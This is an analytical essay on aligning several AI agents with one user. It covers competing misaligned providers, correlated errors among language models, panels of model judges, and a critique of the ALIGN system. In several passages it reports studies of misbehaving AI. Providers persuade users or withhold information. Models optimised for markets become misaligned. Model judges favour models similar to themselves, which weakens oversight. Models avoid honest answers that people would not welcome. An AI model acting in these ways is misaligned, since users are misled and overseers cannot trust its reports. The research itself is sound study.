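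Each provider first commits to a *conversation rule* that specifies how its model responds at every point in a conversation. This commitment represents training a model and deploying it with fixed weights. The user observes the rules, talks to the models and picks the action that seems best to her. Every provider's payoff depends on her action, even if she learned nothing from its model. In the proposal called AI safety via debate, by contrast, two models argue and each aims only to have a human judge declare it the winner.

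The main condition is that a weighted average of the providers' utilities comes close to the user's utility. If $x(a,\theta)$ is her utility and $y_i(a,\theta)$ is provider $i$'s, there must be nonnegative weights $w_i$ that sum to 1 and a constant $c$ such that, for every action and state,

$$\left|\sum_i w_i\, y_i(a,\theta) + c - x(a,\theta)\right| \leq \varepsilon.$$

The condition can hold with $\varepsilon = 0$ even if every provider is badly misaligned. Suppose four manufacturers each make a different one of four drugs, and each manufacturer's utility is the doctor's plus a bonus of 0.4 when she prescribes its drug. The average of their utilities is then hers plus 0.1 whichever drug she prescribes, and adding a constant doesn't change which drug is best.

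The experts with biases of $+1/12$ and $-1/12$ also satisfy the condition exactly, because the average of their utilities is

$$-\frac12\left[\left(a - \theta - \tfrac1{12}\right)^2 + \left(a - \theta + \tfrac1{12}\right)^2\right] = -(a-\theta)^2 - \frac1{144}.$$

Two experts who both want too much can't satisfy it exactly, since any average of their utilities peaks above $\theta$.

### Why the user does well

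Collina and colleagues compare the user's payoff with what she would get from a single, perfectly aligned provider. In their first theorem, such a provider could teach her the best action given everything that she and the providers know. They then show that she loses at most $2\varepsilon$ in any equilibrium:

1. Any provider could switch to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use. The user would learn her best action and take it, whichever provider had switched.
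2. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching. Each provider's utility is therefore at least as high as it would be after the switch, and so is the weighted average of their utilities.
3. The weighted average differs from the user's utility by at most $\varepsilon$, apart from a constant. Her equilibrium payoff is therefore within $2\varepsilon$ of what she would get after the switch.

When $\varepsilon$ is zero, any outcome worse for the user than talking to an aligned provider must also be worse for at least one of the actual providers, so that provider would rather tell her the truth.

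In one of their examples, a judge has to convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability $2/3$. A correct verdict is worth 2 to her and an incorrect one is worth 1. The prosecutor gets the same utility as she does if she convicts and nothing if she acquits, and the reverse is true for the defence lawyer. The two lawyers' utilities therefore add up to hers.

If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict on what she already knows. The defence lawyer reveals every innocent defendant but makes half of the guilty ones look the same. The judge breaks ties in favour of acquittal, so she acquits all of these defendants and expects $5/3$ instead of the 2 she would get with full information. But this isn't an equilibrium, because given the defence lawyer's strategy, the prosecutor expects $2/3$ but could get $4/3$ by revealing the truth.

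If both lawyers were prosecutors, silence would be an equilibrium in which the judge always convicts and again expects $5/3$, even with a hundred more prosecutors. Full disclosure by both would also be an equilibrium, since neither could hide what the other revealed. But the theorem's guarantee covers every equilibrium, and the silent one rules out such a guarantee here.

Collina and colleagues also prove the $2\varepsilon$ bound for a user who tests all the models and then uses only the best one. The bound then holds whether or not an aligned provider could teach her the best action. A third theorem covers a user who reports her beliefs honestly and sometimes makes mistakes in choosing her action, but it adds error terms and requires a condition on how her information relates to the providers'.

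These theorems don't extend directly to delegated search. The first step of the proof relies on all the providers having the same information, so any of them can give the user what she needs. In delegated search, only the agent who found the best candidate can propose it. If he dislikes it, another agent who would gladly have proposed it doesn't help the principal.

The theorems also assume that the user correctly judges how useful each model is. If she can't, competition may not help, because a provider can gain by persuading her without informing her. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experimental evidence that optimising language models for market success can make them misaligned, and points to the commercial incentives for more persuasive sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts.

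### Individual biases and a shared bias

The weighted-average condition is easier to satisfy when providers are misaligned in different ways. We can write provider $i$'s utility as

$$y_i = x + b + e_i,$$

where $b$ is a bias that all the providers share and $e_i$ is provider $i$'s own. Both can depend on the action and the state. The weighted average is then

$$\sum_i w_i\, y_i = x + b + \sum_i w_i\, e_i.$$

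If the individual biases are independent and average zero, the last term shrinks as the number of providers grows. The shared bias stays the same whatever the weights, and the constant $c$ can remove it only if the bias is the same for every action and state. Suppose it adds 0.2 to the value of some actions and nothing to others. Even if the individual biases cancel completely, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and the theorem's bound on the user's loss is 0.2 however many providers there are.

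In the drug example, adding a generic that none of the four manufacturers sells would create a shared bias. The average utility would include a bonus of 0.1 for each branded drug and nothing for the generic, so $\varepsilon$ would rise from 0 to 0.05. The doctor could then lose up to 0.1, because every manufacturer would prefer her to prescribe its own drug and none would gain from recommending the generic.

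To see how much averaging helps, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of each provider's total bias, $b + e_i$, and let $r$ be the correlation between two providers' total biases. If all biases average zero, the mean squared bias of an equally weighted average is

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

With $r = 0$, averaging 100 providers removes 99% of the mean squared bias of a single one. With $r = 0.5$, averaging 100 removes only 49.5%, and averaging four already removes 37.5%. When $r$ is negative, the biases of a few providers can cancel exactly, as they do for four providers with $r = -1/3$ or two with $r = -1$.

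This $r$ is the correlation between the providers' departures from the user's utility. The agent-agent correlation is between their whole utilities, so it can be 1 either because they all match the user perfectly or because they all share the same bias. To tell which, the user has to compare the providers' utilities with her own, not just with each other.

Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could hold because developers try to align their models but err in different directions. They prove that enough providers will satisfy it with high probability if each provider's utility is drawn independently with a mean exactly equal to the user's utility. This assumption sets $b$ to zero. Even then, with ten actions and ten states, their bound requires 415 providers to guarantee a 95% chance that $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.1. A real market has far fewer providers, so the theorem looks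 more promising for the drug example, where a few biases offset each other by design.

### Testing the condition

To test whether a combination of misaligned models can match a user, Collina and colleagues generated 100 variations of a prompt for each of two tasks. In the first, GPT-4.1-mini rated the morality of 1,000 scenarios, and its ratings under the original prompt stood in for the user's. In the second, the models rated films, and average human ratings represented the user. With all 100 variations, the best nonnegative combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single variation on the moral scenarios, and 75% lower on the films.

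The simple average did poorly on both tasks, and on the films it was worse than the best single variation. If the variations had differed from the human ratings only through independent errors, averaging 100 of them should have removed most of the error. The poor result on the films suggests that the variations shared a bias, although weights fitted to the human ratings recovered much of the loss. The moral scenarios can't be used to detect GPT-4.1-mini's biases relative to people, because the same model supplied both the user's ratings and the variations.

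They also compared nine language models with people who had answered public opinion surveys. For 50 randomly chosen respondents on each of several topics, the best nonnegative combination of the models was consistently closer to the respondent than the best single model. But these experiments measure average squared error, while $\varepsilon$ in the theorem is the largest error for any action and state. A combination can fit well on average and still be far off for the action that every provider wants the user to take.

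Separate simulations calculated equilibria for small markets with up to six providers. The user always got at least as much as the theorem predicts, and in some cases exactly that much. Most of these markets improved substantially when a second provider joined. The simulations solved for the providers' best strategies from tables of utilities, so they don't show whether actual companies or models would behave this way.

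### Several users

Users want different things, so a set of providers may suit one user and not another. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the model to many users in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. They assume that each provider's utility is a sum of parts, one for each user's action, and that a weighted combination of the providers' parts for a given user comes close to that user's utility.

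If providers can offer each user a different model, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned provider. The providers may now have different information, and the aligned provider in this comparison knows only what every one of them knows. The guarantee therefore doesn't account for anything that only one provider has discovered.

If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, there can be an equilibrium in which users learn essentially nothing. A provider may withhold information because it dislikes what some users would do with it, even if withholding it hurts every user. Collina and colleagues restore the guarantee under further assumptions, mainly that the relevant providers' utilities are close to weighted combinations of the users' utilities. When they tested both conditions on survey data, with demographic groups as the users,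 the errors were about 40% larger for this condition than for the weaker one. The guarantee is also less stable with a common model, because a new user with unusual preferences can destroy it for everyone else, whereas with personalised models the original users keep it.

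## When agents find the same candidates or make the same errors

An extra agent may add little even if all the agents want exactly what the principal wants, because he may find the same candidates as the others or make the same mistakes.

In the running example, four aligned agents with three candidates each give the principal 0.92 if all twelve candidates are different. If all four find the same three candidates, she gets 0.75, the same as from one agent. Partial overlap lowers her payoff much less. If there are only twelve ideas to find and each agent finds three at random, the four together find about eight different ideas on average, and the best is worth 0.89. If there are only six ideas to find, the best is worth 0.85.

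How much correlation hurts the principal also depends on how she uses the agents' work. She may pool their answers by averaging or voting, or choose the best one.

### Averaging estimates

Suppose an agency asks $n$ engineers what a telescope will cost. Each engineer's error averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two engineers' errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average estimate combines $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, which gives the same formula as for the AI providers' biases:

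$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big] = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

The average of $m$ independent estimates has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the *equivalent number* of independent engineers:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} \;\leq\; \frac1\rho.$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, four engineers are worth 1.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98, and adding more never brings the total to two. Even at $\rho = 0.1$, a thousand engineers are worth slightly less than ten independent ones.

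To see why, we can split each error into a common part and an individual part,

$$\sigma\big(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\big),$$

where $Z_0$ and all the $Z_i$ are independent with variance 1. As with the providers' biases, averaging shrinks only the individual parts.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources with normally distributed errors are worth a smaller number of independent ones, and derived upper bounds on the precision of their combined information. Survey statisticians use the Kish design effect in the same way, to treat a sample of people who resemble each other as a smaller number of independent people.

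### Majority votes

When an answer is either right or wrong, the principal can have the agents vote. She can then use the equivalent number to calculate how much the share of correct votes varies, but not how often the majority is right.

Suppose each member of two panels is right on 80% of questions. In panel A, every member is right on the same half of the questions and has a 60% chance of being right on each of the others. In panel B, every member has a 90% chance of being right on each of the same four fifths of the questions and a 40% chance on each of the others. On any given question, the members err independently. The correlation between two members' errors is 0.25 in both panels, so neither panel is worth more than four independent agents.

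As panel A grows, its majority becomes right on almost every question. Panel B does best with five members, whose majority is right 86% of the time. It gets worse with more members, because the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on the hard questions. A very large panel B is right 80% of the time, no better than one member.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the chance that a majority vote among very many agents is wrong equals the chance of drawing a question that a single agent gets right less than half the time.

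If we assume a particular distribution, we can calculate this limit from the correlation. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives the formula for agents who answer correctly whenever a normally distributed score is above zero. If each agent errs 20% of the time, an unlimited panel errs 12% of the time when the scores have a correlation of 0.5, and 19% when they have a correlation of 0.9. (These are correlations between the scores, which differ from the correlations between the errors.)

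### Choosing the best candidate

Now suppose each agent finds one candidate and the principal takes the best. The candidates' values to her are normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have correlation $\rho$. We can split them in the same way as the errors:

$$x_i = \mu + \sigma\big(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\big).$$

The common part is the same for every candidate, so the best candidate is the one with the highest $Z_i$. Since $Z_0$ averages zero,

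$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i x_i\big] = \mu + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_n,$$

where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal draws. Correlation therefore multiplies the gain from choosing by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

The table gives this gain in units of $\sigma$, along with the equivalent number for averaging.

| Correlation | Gain, best of 4 | Gain, best of 16 | Gain, best of 100 | Equivalent number, 4 agents | 16 agents | 100 agents |
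|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from 16 to 100 agents hardly improves an average, but it raises the value of the best candidate by another half a standard deviation. Averaging reaches a ceiling because it can't remove the error that the agents share. Choosing the best candidate has no such ceiling because the gain depends only on the differences between candidates, and each new agent might offer a better one.

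The improvement is slow, though. To match the gain from four independent agents, the principal needs nine agents at a correlation of 0.5 and about a thousand at 0.9. The improvement continues indefinitely only because a normal distribution has no maximum. If candidates' values are uniformly distributed instead, the best can never be worth more than 1.

An agent who searches differently can be useful even if he is worse on average. Suppose the principal already has one agent. An equally good second agent whose candidate has a correlation of 0.9 with the first agent's adds $0.18\sigma$. An independent agent adds as much even if his candidates are worth $1.1\sigma$ less on average, but to get this gain the principal has to recognise when the weaker agent has the better candidate. Similarly, a 2004 theorem by Hong and Page shows that a diverse group can outperform a group of individually better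 agents, but *When Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that the theorem requires an effective way of combining the agents' answers and doesn't specify one.

The same advantage exists for answers that are right or wrong. A principal who can recognise a correct answer needs only one agent to find it. With four members of panel B, there is a 97% chance that at least one is right, whereas the majority vote of a large panel of the same kind would be right only 80% of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) draws this distinction for repeated answers from a language model. As more answers are sampled, the vote converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right, while the chance of having at least one correct answer keeps rising.

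### When the principal can't recognise the best candidate

So far, the principal has known each candidate's true value. Suppose instead that she gives each one a score and takes the highest. If scores and values are jointly normal, and $\lambda$ is their correlation among candidates for the same task, her expected gain becomes

$$\lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_n.$$

If $\lambda$ is zero, adding agents doesn't help her. If it is negative, adding agents makes her worse off, because there are more bad candidates that she could mistake for good ones.

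If the principal overrates every candidate by the same amount, she still picks the best one. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) models noisy measurements with a common error of this kind, which cancels when candidates are compared. For a given amount of noise in each score, she therefore chooses better if her errors are correlated across candidates.

The harmful errors are those she shares with the agents. Suppose mathematicians submit proofs, and some use a shortcut that makes a proof look more elegant but also makes it wrong. Neither they nor the principal notice the problem. If a proof's merit is $a$ and the effect of the shortcut is $b$, her score is $a + b$ but the true value is $a - b$. When $a$ and $b$ are independent,

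$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a) - \mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b)}.$$

If the effect of the shortcut varies a third as much as merit does, she loses half the gain from choosing. If the effect varies as much as merit does, she loses the whole gain, no matter how many mathematicians she asks.

A judge can also look reliable overall but be useless for this choice. In an example from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), four answers to one question have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge who gives them all the same score picks at random, so the average quality of his pick is 0.74. Across many questions, his scores may still correlate well with quality because he can tell easy questions from hard ones. But $\lambda$ depends only on how well he ranks answers to the same question.

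### How similar language models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions on another leaderboard, which has more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

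We can't use these agreement rates as $\rho$ in the formulas above. They measure whether two models choose the same wrong answer, whereas $\rho$ for right-or-wrong answers depends on how often both are wrong. If two models erred on the same questions but chose different wrong answers each time, their errors would have a correlation of 1 and an agreement rate of zero.

We can put the two agreement rates on the same scale if we assume that, when both models are wrong, they share a misconception with some probability and otherwise choose wrong options at random. That probability is then 0.40 on the first leaderboard and 0.34 on the second. Both figures are probably overestimates, since some wrong options are more tempting than others even to people who have nothing in common.

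Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Sharing an architecture added about 8 points on the second. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the regression accounted for company and, on the second leaderboard, architecture. Part of this trend could come from the questions, because very accurate models may be marked wrong mainly where a question is misleading or its official answer is mistaken. With a mistaken official answer, the models would be agreeing on the right answer.

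Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure starts from $c$, how often two models give the same answer, and subtracts $c_0$, how often independent models with the same accuracies would do so:

$$\kappa = \frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}.$$

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, $c_0$ is about 0.65. If they agree on 80% of their answers, $\kappa$ is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option. $\kappa$ equals the correlation between the models' errors when there are only two options, the models are equally accurate, and each is certain of its answers.

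Both studies found that shared errors distort a model's judgement of other models. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, where the researchers could check the answers, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. So a principal who uses one language model to choose among the proposals of similar models may have a low $\lambda$.

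### What a panel of models is worth

Several studies calculate how many independent judges a panel of language models is worth. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, which makes the panel worth about 2.6 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were worth about two.

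Ignoring this correlation can make weak evidence look strong. In one example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges each compared the same 100 pairs of answers. Their preference is statistically significant in a test that treats the 1,000 votes as independent ($z = 2.03$), but not in one that treats each pair as a single observation ($z = 1.52$).

Copies of a single model are worth even less. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave difficult multiple-choice questions to teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Before the copies communicated, the correlation between their errors was 0.96, so 30 copies were worth about 1.04 independent ones. The copies ran at a low temperature, which limits how much a model's answers vary. A higher temperature would probably have reduced the correlation.

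By contrast, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that separate calls to the same model err independently if they use different random seeds, although it also considers relaxing this assumption. If five calls each had an independent 5% chance of error, their majority would be wrong about 0.1% of the time. But if the model always gets the same 5% of questions wrong, the majority is also wrong 5% of the time. Different seeds make the calls independent draws for a given question, but they don't change which questions the model is likely to get wrong.

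Using different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. For a large panel divided equally among $G$ families, a formula that Bertalanič and Fortuna derive puts the limit of the equivalent number at

$$\frac{1}{\rho_w/G + (1 - 1/G)\,\rho_b},$$

where $\rho_w$ is the correlation within families and $\rho_b$ the correlation between them. With these values, the limit is 1.9 for one family, 2.5 for three and 2.9 for an unlimited number.

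If one family has many more members than the others, a simple vote gives it too much weight. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes voting within each family first and then between families. This helps when family sizes are unequal and each family is usually right, but it discards information if members of the same family are fairly independent.

Letting agents talk to each other can increase the correlation. When Bertalanič and Fortuna's thirty copies debated arithmetic problems, measured agreement among the copies rose from 0.51 to 0.78. Individual copies corrected far more errors than they introduced, and the team's accuracy rose from 10% to 26%. But copies that only reviewed their own earlier answers did just as well, at 28%, so the improvement seems to have come from trying the problem again, not from hearing other agents' answers.

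### Voting compared with the best single model

A panel can be worth more than one independent judge and still do no better than its best member. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* didn't meaningfully outperform its best judge on any dataset, though the one in *SynthAVE* outperformed every individual judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-judge panels that could be formed from its five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), voting beat the best member in about 10% of three-model groups, but a perfect selector would have beaten it in all of them.

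Voting can be much less accurate than perfect selection. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The last figure doesn't show that the models collectively knew the law, because if fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. A principal benefits from a correct answer only if she can recognise it, which is much easier when the answer is a computer program she can run than when it is the answer to a legal question she can't answer herself.

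### Adding agents to longer tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested teams of models on multi-step tasks, such as analysing a company's finances or fixing software. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with models up to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so adding agents divided the same amount of work among more of them, much as the running example divides twelve candidates.

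On average, teams did about as well as single agents (0.3% worse), but results ranged from 70% worse to 81% better depending on the task and the team's structure. The largest gain was on financial analysis, where a coordinating agent assigned different parts of the question to different agents, which raised the average score from 0.35 to 0.63. The formulas for averaging and choosing don't cover this gain, because the agents did different jobs. On a planning task in which each step depended on the previous one, every team structure did worse than a single agent.

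Teams whose members worked separately scored 0.37 on average, compared with 0.47 for single agents. These teams joined their members' outputs together without voting or checking which was best, so they had no gain from averaging or choosing to offset the loss from dividing the budget.

The number of agents had no significant effect by itself. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the evidence is mixed. After they allow for similarities within each benchmark, teams still do significantly better on tasks where single agents do well, but the interaction between single-agent success and team size, from which they derive the threshold, is no longer significant. On two later benchmarks, though, the threshold correctly predicted 94% of the cases they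 checked.

In a separate test with one to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when its agents debated as equals. When total computation is fixed, each additional agent leaves less for the others. The study also reports how much the agents' outputs overlap, but this measures similar text or duplicated work, not correlated errors.

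Mixing models didn't reliably help either. Among 13 mixed teams on a web-search task, those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2 points higher, which Kim, Gu and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger model in each mix. A weaker model can help if it makes different errors, but if the team can't tell when that model is right, the model's mistakes may outweigh the benefit.

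## When a shared task makes independence unrealistic

When several language models answer the same question for the same principal, it seems unlikely that their utilities would be unrelated to hers. Zhu and colleagues give this as their reason for replacing independent utilities with positively correlated ones in ALIGN. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Every agent works on the principal's own problem.
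2. An agent's utility for an answer rises with the answer's quality.
3. The principal's utility for an answer also rises with its quality.
4. The principal's utility and the agents' utilities are therefore positively correlated.

### What the argument needs

A shared task alone gives little reason to expect correlated utilities. It determines which candidates the agents look for, but they can prefer one candidate to another for any reason. For example, grant applicants all work on the topic the agency announced, but an applicant may still rank his projects by the equipment they would bring to his laboratory.

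When agents work on the same problem, their candidates are correlated, because a hard question is hard for everyone. A shared task is therefore a better reason to doubt that the agents' findings are independent of each other than to doubt that $x$ and $y$ are independent. ALIGN's theorem on the first-best value still assumes independent candidates. That assumption may be reasonable for a single question, since the agents generate their answers separately.

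The second and third premises don't guarantee the conclusion either. Let $a$ be the correlation between an agent's utility and quality, and $b$ the correlation between the principal's utility and quality. The correlation between the two utilities can then be as low as

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)},$$

which is positive only if $a^2 + b^2 > 1$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.8, the utilities have a correlation of at least 0.28. If both are 0.5, it could be as low as $-0.5$. That would require the agent and the principal to depart from quality in opposite directions, for example because he likes long answers and she likes short ones. If their departures are unrelated, the correlation is simply $ab$, or 0.25 here.

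### Agents with their own agendas

An adviser paid by commission can work on the principal's problem and still have interests opposed to hers. Suppose a saver asks several advisers to recommend a fund. Each fund earns $g$ before charges and pays the adviser a commission $c$ out of her money, so it is worth $x = g - c$ to her. If $g$ and $c$ are independent and have equal variance, an adviser who cares only about his commission has a principal-agent correlation of $-0.71$.

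Most advisers also want satisfied clients. If an adviser's utility is $y = c + wx$, where $w$ is the weight he puts on the saver's gain, the correlation is positive only if

$$w > \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Var}(c)}.$$

For the correlation to be positive, an agent choosing a fund for a saver has to put a weight of more than one half on her gain if commissions vary as much as returns, but only more than one fifth if returns have four times the variance. The saver can therefore learn more about the sign of the correlation from how much commissions vary relative to returns than from the fact that all the agents are looking for a fund for her.

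Independence is a better model when the agents' interests are unrelated to the principal's, as with the laboratories that want a microscope. A company that deploys a language model to recommend products, including some that the company sells, is more like the adviser.

Language models may also have preferences that no one intended. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The models weren't choosing between answers to a single question, but an agent with these tendencies might propose the less tedious of two plans, or the more welcome of two diagnoses,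 even if the other would be better for the principal.

### How ALIGN works

ALIGN doesn't rely on the models' own preferences, because its software assigns each agent a utility. In the main experiment, the agents are three small open-weight models (a Mistral model, Zephyr-7B and Phi-3-Mini), and another small model is the principal. For each mathematics question, the system goes through these steps:

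1. Each agent generates candidate answers with 16 runs of a tree search, which tries different sequences of up to five reasoning steps.
2. The software sets the agent's utility for an answer equal to the share of the agent's $K$ samples that gave that answer, a quantity known as *self-consistency*:
$$y_i(a) = \frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K \mathbf{1}[\omega_{i,j} = a].$$
3. Each agent submits one answer, drawn at random from a probability distribution over its candidates.
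4. The principal ranks the submissions. Agent $i$ gets a rank score $r_i$, which is $+1$ for the top answer, $-1$ for the bottom one and something in between for the rest.
5. The agent's reward is $r_i\, y_i(a)$. The software adds up the rewards over all rounds so far and makes the probability of each candidate proportional to the exponential of 0.1 times its total.
6. The system repeats steps 3 to 5 for up to 20 rounds, and the principal selects the final answer.

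This payoff differs from the winner-only payoff in the theorem's proof, and its negative rank scores can lead an agent to submit an answer it values less. Rank scores between 0 and 1 would remove this incentive.

The update in step 5 is also peculiar because, as printed, it multiplies the self-consistency of *every* candidate by the rank score of the answer the agent submitted. Suppose an agent has two candidates with self-consistencies of 0.6 and 0.3, and starts with a 50% chance of submitting each. Its chance of submitting the more common answer rises to 65% if it ranks first in all 20 rounds, and falls to 35% if it ranks last in all of them. The agent therefore learns whether to trust its most common answer, but not which of its answers the principal prefers.

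To learn that, the agent would need to know how each candidate would have ranked. If the principal always ranked the second answer highest and the first lowest, an agent with this information would raise the second answer's probability from 50% to 86%. Zhu and colleagues' proof that each agent eventually does almost as well as it would with its best fixed strategy assumes that agents get this fuller feedback.

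They also claim that the agents' average behaviour approaches an equilibrium. But with three agents, 16 candidates each and 95% confidence, one term of their bound on what the agents could gain by deviating is about 5 after 20 rounds. Rewards lie between $-1$ and $+1$, so no agent could gain more than 2, and the theorem guarantees nothing about a game this short.

### Measured correlations in ALIGN

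Zhu and colleagues checked their assumption by having the principal score the agents' answers and then calculating the correlation between those scores and each agent's self-consistency. The table shows the average correlation across questions and the share of questions on which the correlation was positive. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and GSM-Hard repeats the GSM8K problems with larger numbers.

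| Agent | MATH | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.49 (91%) | 0.26 (73%) | 0.41 (83%) |
| Zephyr | 0.51 (91%) | 0.27 (73%) | 0.38 (83%) |
| Phi | 0.49 (93%) | 0.16 (66%) | 0.22 (72%) |
| Average accuracy of the agents before the game | 29.6% | 57.6% | 22.2% |

All the averages are positive, so full independence describes this system poorly. But if the scores were unrelated, about half of the questions would still show a positive correlation by chance, so 66% is weaker evidence than it seems. The effect on the principal's payoff might also be modest. In the running example, correlations of 0.16 to 0.51 would raise her payoff from four agents from 0.80 to between 0.83 and 0.88.

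Zhu and colleagues were right to calculate the correlation separately for each question, because an agent chooses among answers to one question. Pooling them could have created a correlation just because some questions are easier than others.

They also tested the assumption that an agent doesn't submit an answer when it has another that both it and the principal prefer. This held for 89% to 98% of questions, depending on the agent and the benchmark.

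However, neither check uses the correct answers. The principal's utility is the score it gives each answer, so a high correlation shows only that the models score answers similarly. Suppose a question requires a conversion from minutes to hours, and an agent gives the unconverted answer, 120, in ten samples and the correct answer, 2, in six. If the principal also omits the conversion and scores 120 above 2, the correlation between their utilities is $+1$, even though both rank the wrong answer higher.

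Shared mistakes of this kind could explain why the correlation is highest on MATH, where the agents were initially wrong about 70% of the time, and lowest on GSM8K, where they were mostly right. Another possible explanation is that agents produce fewer distinct answers to easier questions. With only two answers, the correlation is always $+1$ or $-1$ unless the scores are tied, so an average over such questions is erratic.

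The benchmarks come with answer keys, so it would be easy to find out how much of the agreement reflects quality. Let $r_{xy}$ be the correlation between the principal's and an agent's utilities, and let $r_{xq}$ and $r_{yq}$ be their correlations with correctness. The correlation that remains after allowing for correctness is

$$\frac{r_{xy} - r_{xq}\,r_{yq}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xq}^2)(1-r_{yq}^2)}}.$$

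Suppose $r_{xy}$ is 0.5, about the level on MATH. If both utilities have a correlation of 0.7 with correctness, controlling for correctness leaves a correlation of only 0.02 between them, so correctness accounts for nearly all the agreement. If both have a correlation of 0.2 with correctness, 0.48 remains, and the models agree mainly about something else. In the second case, the principal would choose confidently among the proposals but gain little from doing so.

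### Accuracy with several agents

The next table compares ALIGN's accuracy with the best baseline and with its own best agent, before and after the game. One baseline is a majority vote over 16 answers. Another, rStar, uses a model to check and score the agents' answers.

| Test | Best baseline | ALIGN | Best agent before | Best agent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 33.0% (rStar) | 34.8% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
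| GSM8K | 62.8% (vote) | 64.3% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| GSM-Hard | 24.1% (vote) | 24.6% | 23.9% | 24.4% |
| MATH, three copies of Mistral | 33.0% (rStar) | 34.4% | 33.4% | 34.2% |
| MATH, Llama 2 as principal | 26.8% (rStar) | 29.1% | 31.4% | 33.1% |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 as principal | 50.0% (rStar) | 60.3% | 60.7% | 61.7% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 2 as principal | 28.1% (rStar) | 29.4% | 30.3% | 31.2% |

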